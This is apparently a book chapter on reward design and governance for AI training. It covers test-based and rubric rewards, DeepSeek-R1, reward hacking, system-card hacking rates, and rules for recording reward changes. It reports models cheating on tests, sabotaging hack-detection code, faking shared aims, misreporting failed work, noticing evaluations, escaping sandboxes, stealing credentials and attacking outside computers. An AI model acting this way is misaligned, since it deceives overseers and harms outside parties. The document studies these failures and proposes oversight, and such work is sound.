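OpenAI's reward for a playful style depended on a judgement about style that happened to favour goblins. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a known solution or running the program. These checks are an important source of reward for coding models and for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They are harder to game than a thumbs-up, but they cover only part of what people want from an answer.

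### Tests, exact answers and rubrics

Unit tests check a program's output only on chosen inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. It may also be insecure, slow or unreadable. Similarly, a model can pass an exact-answer check by reaching the right number through faulty reasoning. A badly written check can also reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2.

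Essays and medical advice can't be checked by running tests, as code can, so developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points, and have a language model apply it. Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches gives 5 points for listing warning signs, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for plain language. An answer that does all three but also recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller scores 10 out of 10, because no criterion mentions doses. The grader may also give points for false claims, such as a statement by the model being trained that it has checked its sources.

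*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that the choice of reward depends largely on whether developers can run the model's output and how much running it costs.

| Task | Can developers run the result? | Usual main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program from a description | Yes, cheaply | Tests passed |
| Fixing a reported fault in a large project | Yes, but slowly | Tests passed, with cheaper signals to help |
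| Completing a fragment of code | Often not | Similarity to the real continuation |
| Describing code in words | No | Similarity to a reference description |
| Finding security flaws | Seldom | Agreement with labelled examples |
| Generating inputs that might crash a program | Yes | How much of the program the inputs reach |

SWE-RL scores a code repair by its similarity to a reference repair. This avoids running the project's tests but can penalise a correct repair that takes a different approach.

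Developers also have to decide how to combine signals. If a program earns 1 point for passing its tests and up to 1 for good reasoning, a broken program with excellent reasoning can score almost as high as a working one with poor reasoning. Posterior-GRPO, another system in the survey, gives credit for reasoning only after the program has passed, which makes correctness a constraint, like BCOOLER's temperature limits. Masud and colleagues recommend this approach for writing programs.

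### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published one of the fullest accounts of how to reward a reasoning model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper that later appeared in Nature, first describe R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any worked examples. Its reward was

reward = accuracy + format.

The reward has two equally weighted terms. The accuracy term depends on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. The format term rewards the model for putting its reasoning between set markers.

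For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and training compares them using

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one and nothing else affects the reward. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9.

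This helps a model learn from rare successes on hard problems, but it also amplifies rare cheating. If the only passing answer exploits a weak test, training reinforces it nearly four times as strongly as a correct answer to a problem the model solves half the time. If a faulty task has no legitimate solution, exploits are the only successes that training can reinforce.

R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. They tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language stayed consistent and its mathematics scores were about the same, but its coding scores fell slightly. The team accepted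 the lower coding scores because people prefer readable reasoning.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make the language term much more important on questions the model has already mastered. An answer with a tenth of its words in the wrong language loses only 0.1 points. But if all 16 answers to a question are correct, and half score 1.0 for language and half 0.9, the advantages are 1 and −1. That gap is as large as the one between right and wrong answers when the model gets half of them right.

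### Why DeepSeek limited its reward models

Guo and colleagues didn't use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found that a policy learns to exploit such models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model also takes more computation and complicates the process.

For general requests, where no rule could judge the answer, DeepSeek trained two reward models. One scored helpfulness and was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. The other scored safety and was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

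The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the team used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400. They had found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse.

The short final phase seems to have avoided this problem. R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 during that phase, and its score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The ArenaHard gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model judges the test and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to produce the comparisons behind its helpfulness reward. The reward and the test therefore shared much of their definition of a good answer, as at YouTube.

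Checkable rewards can also be slow to compute. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the tests took so long to run, and R1 improved only modestly on its predecessor at those tasks.

### More weight on syntax, worse syntax

DeepSeek gave accuracy and format equal weight. An experiment from July 2026 shows how unpredictable other choices can be. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to turn written descriptions of business procedures into diagrams. The reward was a weighted sum of three automatic scores from 0 to 1:

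- **Syntax:** how well the diagram follows 16 rules of the notation.
- **Readability:** how simple it is on 15 measures.
- **Faithfulness:** how closely it matches a reference diagram on seven measures.

An invalid diagram scored −1. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that had first learned from example diagrams. The scores in the table cover only valid diagrams.

| Reward | Syntax | Readability | Faithfulness | Valid diagrams out of 105 |
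|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples only) | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| 60% on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| 60% on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| 60% on faithfulness | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

Raising the weight on syntax from a third to 60% lowered the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662. Each of the other two scores was also lower when it had the extra weight than under equal weights.

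The syntax-heavy reward didn't rank bad diagrams above good ones. If one applies it to the valid diagrams from both policies, the averages are

trained with equal weights: 0.6 × 0.926 + 0.2 × 0.934 + 0.2 × 0.594 ≈ 0.86

trained with 60% on syntax: 0.6 × 0.662 + 0.2 × 0.884 + 0.2 × 0.551 ≈ 0.68.

The policy trained with equal weights scores higher on the syntax-heavy reward than the policy trained with that reward, so training with it failed to find the better policy. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the model's four attempts at each diagram often had similar syntax scores, which gave training little useful information once syntax dominated the reward. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

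The effect also depended on the model. Qwen 2.5 14B, a larger model, scored 0.888 for syntax with equal weights and 0.881 with the extra weight, which isn't a significant difference. Without the example diagrams, Llama's syntax score rose from 0.664 to 0.769 with the extra weight, though only 26 of its diagrams were valid. Chance also affects the scores, since two Llama runs with mathematically identical rewards scored 0.869 and 0.926. That gap is much smaller than the fall to 0.662, but one result per setting is too little to tell how often such a fall would happen.

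The experiment is good evidence that changing a reward's weight does not simply raise or lower one quality. It gives weaker support to the researchers' advice to start with equal weights, because they tried only one unequal ratio.

A penalty can also have unintended effects. When the researchers stopped deducting a point for invalid diagrams, Qwen produced about as many valid ones as before (104, compared with 101), but its syntax score fell to 0.750 and it began drawing nearly the same simple diagram for every description. The penalty had apparently been keeping its diagrams varied.

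### When cheating in training spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on tests during training could do much more damage to a model than making it a worse programmer. They started with a model that had only learned to predict text and told it about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through extra training documents or the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks whose tests they knew a model could pass by cheating.

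The model learned to cheat and also began misbehaving in ways the reward had never reinforced. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

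Three changes to training reduced the wider misbehaviour: preventing the model from cheating, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The third change, called inoculation prompting, reduced the misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. According to the researchers, a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with being malicious. But inoculation prompting doesn't fix the reward, so the model still learns to write programs that only appear to work.

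Because the researchers had told the model how to cheat, the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training. Anthropic has since run a larger experiment, training a model the size of its Opus models on 80 production environments (training tasks with their tools and graders) that had known weaknesses. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its isolated test system, stole credentials and attacked outside computers to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks.

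The larger model's misbehaviour was narrower than in the 2025 study. The model appeared well behaved whenever there was no clear grader or misbehaving could not raise its score, and the researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. Such a model is harder to catch, because an audit without an obvious score to win could easily miss the problem.

### Measuring and repairing hacking in Claude

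AI companies report some of their tests for reward hacking in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic monitored the model's behaviour during training and ran separate tests for reward hacking. Anthropic used automated summaries to review several hundred thousand training transcripts, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of the card. The tests also found new kinds of hack. In one case, the model kept rerunning the same program until a noisy measurement came out in its favour, and described the result in its notes as "same code, lucky measurement".

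One test gives the model coding tasks with no honest solution, so that it must either admit failure or cheat. The digest gives these hacking rates:

| Model | No warning | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The newer model cheated less, especially when told not to, but all four figures are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have used as few as 40 attempts. If so, the models differed by only three attempts when given no warning. A rate of 20% despite an explicit instruction not to cheat is still high.

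Comparisons between models can be wrong even when they use the same test. Anthropic (2025) reported incorrect results for its impossible coding tasks in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It published the correct results in August, with Opus 4.1, and corrected the original card in September. Anyone who compared later models with the original figures would have miscalculated the change.

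OpenAI has measured a related fault, in which a model misreports its work on coding tasks it can't complete. It trained GPT-5 to admit such failures, and in 2025 reported that its rate of misreporting was about 17%, compared with 47% for the earlier o3 model. These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's figures, because a model can cheat openly or lie about a failure without having cheated.

Anthropic has also tested whether its models honestly summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. A blog post by Digital Applied (2026) on the Claude Fable 5 card reports that 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for Mythos 5. The improvement since Sonnet 4.6 is far too large to be noise, though the newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had higher rates than Opus 4.8.

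Rates from everyday use are much lower. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This is consistent with high rates on impossible tasks, because most real tasks can be solved honestly. The figure also covers different behaviour and includes only the cases the monitor noticed. For a company running millions of tasks, one case in 10,000 would mean hundreds of incidents.

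Another difficulty is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Digital Applied reports that, in the Fable 5 card, about 24% of training episodes in coding environments at high risk of hacking showed hidden awareness of grading, and 6% showed the model actively exploiting it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares more recent cards, in which awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until it does, a lower hacking rate could mean that a model is more honest or that it is better at recognising tests.

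The most direct fix is to change the environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

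Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour, and has added tests that include a faulty security exercise with no permitted solution. But it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance. A more capable model can find exploits that an environment's designers missed, so developers have to keep checking environments that once seemed sound.

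Developers can also read a model's chain of thought to see whether it is cheating, provided training hasn't taught the model to hide the cheating. Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. DeepSeek, by contrast, applied its language-consistency reward and its safety reward to R1's chain of thought. These rewards may make the chain of thought more readable and less harmful, but the safety reward could also teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts while still acting on them.

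### How dangerous the remaining hacking is

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Anthropic judges the risk from its current models to be much lower. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that their known misbehaviour would probably do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. The report also relies on monitoring and isolated test systems to limit the damage if something goes wrong. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the company's overall rating of catastrophic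 risk from misalignment at "low", though it had been "very low" earlier in the year.

After the security incidents, Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other work for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged and found no incidents of similar or greater severity beyond the four already known. This is substantial evidence that such break-ins were rare, though the search would have missed serious misbehaviour that didn't involve the internet.

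Outside scrutiny of the company's argument has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and couldn't examine the underlying evidence. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

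Christiano's warning covers the next three years, while Anthropic's rating covers its current models, so both could be right. His concern about grading has experimental support, since Anthropic's researchers have produced dangerous behaviour by rewarding models for cheating. The experiments used environments chosen for their weaknesses, however, and don't show that ordinary training will lead to a takeover. Anthropic's case for low risk is strongest where it relies on records of what its models have done, and weaker where it relies on audits, because the company's larger experiment produced a model that behaved well in ordinary audits but attacked outside computers when doing so could raise its score.

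## Records and approvals for changing a frontier model's objectives

A trading firm in the EU can't substantially update an algorithm until a designated person has approved the change. Neither EU nor Californian law has a similar rule for the rewards used to train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. An AI company can add a reward signal to the training of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users without first telling anyone outside the company. Existing documents, internal reviews and legal duties mostly concern what a model can do or how it should behave, and few deal directly with what its training rewards.

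### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a document that engineers write when they deploy a learning system and keep revising for as long as it runs. It has six sections:

| Section | What engineers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when this reward was in use, and whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, the measures watched but left out of it, and known cases of reward hacking |
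| Institutional interface | Who is affected, whose role the system takes over, and how people can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How the reward terms are measured and scaled, where the data comes from, and any technical tricks with surprisingly large effects |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how well the first kind predicts the second |
| System maintenance | The date of the next revision, events that would bring it forward, and a log of past changes |

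Developers already publish model cards, short summaries of a model's properties, but each card describes only one version. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a series of cards wouldn't be enough, because the cards wouldn't explain why engineers chose a learning method or what evidence would change their minds. The model behind an interface may also change while the interface users see stays the same. And a system can change its environment, as when publishers adapted to Facebook awarding points for comments. The researchers call this exogenous feedback. They doubt engineers can fully predict it, so they want their proposed report to track it after deployment.

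If OpenAI had filled in the second section before ChatGPT's April 2025 update, it would have seen that the reward and the tests both used users' ratings and that neither included a measure of sycophancy.

The sixth section lists the events that should prompt an early revision. Examples in the paper include a safety measure that crosses a set threshold and a group of affected people with the power to demand an audit. If OpenAI had set a threshold of 0.10 on its offline sycophancy test, the latest GPT-4o, at 0.145, would have triggered a revision, but GPT-5's main model, at 0.052, would not have. Engineers choose their own triggers, though, so a team could pick one that never applies. The template also doesn't require anyone to approve a change.

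The paper's main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. It used a language model with 175 billion parameters, and people could flag replies as biased, inappropriate or out of context. Meta planned to use this feedback in later updates. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the report from Meta's published documents and from correspondence with the chatbot's designers. It raises questions that a model card can leave out:

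- Which measures, such as conversation length or the ratio of negative to positive feedback, does Meta use to judge performance?
- How often will it retrain the model?
- Which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline?
- Who can influence the design or veto public use?

The example shows that outsiders can compile such a report if the designers cooperate, but it is much weaker evidence that a company would maintain one itself through years of updates. The researchers also wrote reports for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. The project's website, Reward Reports, offers a template and has advertised for interns to help write more, but it lists no company that keeps a report for its own product.

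### Intended behaviour and actual rewards

The best-known public documents about frontier models' objectives are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both describe how the company wants its models to behave, but neither lists the reward signals used in training or how those signals are weighted.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec leaves out the exact training recipe for each behaviour because the recipe may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec and tests them against it. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models.

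Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. The wording therefore has a fairly clear approval process, but the reward can change while the wording stays the same. In the earlier example of a frank and a flattering answer, three small additions to the reward made the flattering answer more likely, even though a Spec that told the model not to flatter people would have been identical before and after.

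OpenAI gives four reasons why its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the Spec's wording, and it can never cover every situation. It can also accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec, which the company treats as a serious bug. Finally, a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A record of the reward might help explain the last two problems.

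The Spec's "No other objectives" section limits what OpenAI may reward. In it, the company commits to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This promise may be important, because a 2025 OpenAI memo set a target for daily users. But since the promise rules out only "non-beneficial" time, OpenAI can decide which extra use is good for people, and outsiders can't check whether it keeps the promise without seeing the reward.

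They can at least check behaviour using test scenarios OpenAI has released, which cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. These tests can show that a model breaks a rule, but not which reward caused it to.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 revision, which organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also drops much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That may leave more of a model's style to training, which also produced the goblins. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new text and said it was exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*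 (2026), which cites Reuters.

The Spec has a public changelog, so readers can find changes that a summary might omit, but nobody outside OpenAI could check changes to the rewards this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that OpenAI had moved the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. He also found a new top-level rule that the model should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless it is explicitly told otherwise.

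Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Anthropic gives the constitution a more direct role in training. Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible responses, and the rankings can help train later models. Anthropic aims to keep its guidelines, targets and rewards consistent with the constitution, which has final authority if they conflict.

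This connects the document to the reward more closely than the Spec's public account does, but readers still can't work out the reward from it. If one response is kinder and another is franker, the constitution gives reasons to value both qualities, and the ranking depends on how the model applies those reasons. The effect on training depends on how much these rankings count compared with other goals, such as passing coding tests. Anthropic's statement about final authority gives its engineers a standard for correcting a faulty reward, but they first have to notice the conflict, which can be difficult, as the company's own training tasks with exploitable tests show.

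DeepSeek's research paper on R1 gives the terms of the reward for reasoning, the amount of data used to train the reward models and the number of training steps. It covers only one model and contains no commitment to report later changes.

### What triggers an internal review

In November 2026 OpenAI published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers the safeguards on a model from training to release. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises it in detail. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages:

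| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

Before an OpenAI model moves to the next stage, it must pass a review that covers both the model and the safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

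Internal deployment matters most when a reward error has made a model reckless, because the versions staff use can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests the new model for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to see how it behaves.

A change in where people will use the model triggers these reviews. An engineer who changes a reward during research would therefore face a review only when the resulting model was ready for staff to use. That may be late, since training can take weeks, and GPT-5.5 had already begun training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins.

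During training, OpenAI evaluates how easily people can monitor the model. If a new reward taught the model to omit plans to cheat from its chain of thought, this evaluation might reveal the problem before training ends.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment. Such a document could easily include a list of reward signals, since it is hard to explain why a training run is safe without describing what it rewards.

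Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold, leaders accept or reject the advice, and the board committee oversees the leaders. OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how its practices meet legal requirements. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, this newer framework requires updates when a model's capabilities change materially or a new integration raises risk, and a formal review at least once a year.

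The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly calls for the company to review a safety case before releasing a model that has reached certain dangerous capability levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also focuses on capabilities and catastrophic risk, and the company publishes risk reports such as the one METR partly reviewed.

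A reward change could trigger these capability-based reviews if, for example, it made a model much better at hacking. The thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added in April 2025 would have passed all of them, because a model needs no dangerous new capability to flatter people more. OpenAI's promise after the rollback to block releases over personality problems is the commitment most likely to catch a similar error. But it applies to the finished model, not to the reward change itself, and it works only if someone tests for the right fault.

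### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of the reward. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, companies that provide general-purpose models must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. This must cover the training process, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The company must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request but doesn't have to publish it.

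This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

Annex XI doesn't specify how much detail a company must give about what its model optimises for. A company could write that it optimises for correct, helpful and safe responses, or it could list every reward signal with its weight. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements, includes a documentation form. The form's sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences. An equally general answer would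 have been true of ChatGPT both before and after the April 2025 update.

The Code's safety chapter covers the most powerful models. Companies that sign it agree to report to the AI Office which principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and what its system prompt contains. They must also update the report if a material change, such as further training, undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. A new reward function could therefore require an update, but only if it undermines that case, and the company is the first to judge whether it does.

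California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, as CIO Dive notes. When large developers release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses. The Act doesn't require them to reveal what they rewarded in training.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act is more specific about recommender systems. It requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The rule has applied to all but the smallest platforms since February 2024. It doesn't explicitly require numbers, so a platform can explain that comments matter more than likes without revealing whether they count twice or thirty times as much.

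The largest platforms must also explain the design and logic of their recommenders to regulators who ask, and assess risks before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A change as large as Facebook's introduction of meaningful social interactions in 2018 would probably require such an assessment today. This is the closest the law comes to requiring advance review of a new objective, but the platform carries out the assessment itself and doesn't need approval to proceed.

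### Is the reward worth recording?

A complete record of the reward may still be a poor guide to what the trained model will do. For example, when researchers increased the weight on syntax in a reward for drawing business diagrams, one model's syntax got worse. OpenAI's reward for a nerdy style also affected answers in other styles.

This is a good reason not to treat a reward as a description of what a model is trying to do, but a much weaker reason to skip the record, which is mostly useful after something goes wrong. OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing how each reward signal had scored the same responses. If it hadn't known which signals were active, or couldn't separate their scores, it would have had a long list of possible causes for the strange habit. The most useful record would therefore include each signal's scores and the results of behaviour tests before and after each change,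 as well as the weights.

Publishing the reward might also help people game it. Marketers who know that X gives 20 points for copying a link can write posts to encourage it. But publishers on Facebook learned to provoke outrage without seeing the weights, because they could watch which posts did well. Secrecy slows this learning but doesn't stop it, and it also prevents outside researchers from finding faults.

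For a language model, details of how graders work may be more sensitive than the weights. Anthropic's researchers produced a model that cheated on its tests, partly by training it on documents about ways to do so. A detailed public account of a grader's weaknesses could enter the training data of later models and have a similar effect. This is a fairly strong reason to keep test code and known exploits confidential, but it hardly applies to a sentence such as "we added users' ratings to the reward in April".

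Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A competitor could take an afternoon to copy a reward that took months of experiments to tune. Disclosure to a regulator or an independent reviewer avoids most of this problem, and Annex XI already works that way.

OpenAI is trying out private access to some of its internal records for outside evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Staff from the non-profit research lab will work at OpenAI for six weeks starting in December 2026. They can see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from training, safety case documents and some models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI can ask them to remove intellectual property from the public report, but the board's safety committee gets the full version. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI hasn't released.

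The list of what Transluce will see doesn't include reward signals or weights. Its staff can ask OpenAI for more, and they plan to publish which requests it refuses. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access falls short of the promise. The terms still show that reviewers can work with confidential material and publish conclusions, so trade secrets alone would be a poor reason to refuse them a log of reward changes.

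### Review and the speed of repairs

A faulty reward can do harm while engineers wait for approval to fix it. OpenAI started to withdraw the update that made its model flatter users four days after the release began. If every change, including a withdrawal, had needed a two-week review, users would have had the faulty model for more than three times as long.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its safeguards. It had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, 日本時事新聞 reports. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes significant costs and delays to research, but most of the work on safeguards involved securing the computers used for training and testing. Writing down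 a new reward signal and having a second team read the entry would take far less time and money.

To keep reviews from slowing repairs, a company can also let engineers return to an approved version or switch off a reward signal immediately and explain the change afterwards. They would still need approval to add a signal or raise its weight. BCOOLER's rules similarly made it easier to switch the system off than to switch it back on.

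OpenAI can now stop training quickly. On 20 September 2026, an agent practising search tasks found a gap in the training system's isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

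Switching off a signal can cause harm because it gives the remaining signals a larger share of the total weight. Removing a safety penalty could be worse than leaving a faulty style reward in place for another day. A sensible emergency rule would therefore let engineers immediately restore a complete earlier version, whose behaviour the company has already tested, but require at least a brief check before anyone removed a single signal.

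An update can include many small changes to the reward. Reviewing each one in full would be slow and would miss how the changes interact, as they did in the flattery example. A company could instead log every change as engineers make it and review the combined reward once, before the main training run. Reviewers would then see all three shifts towards flattery together, and any fault they found would be much easier to fix than one found in a finished model.
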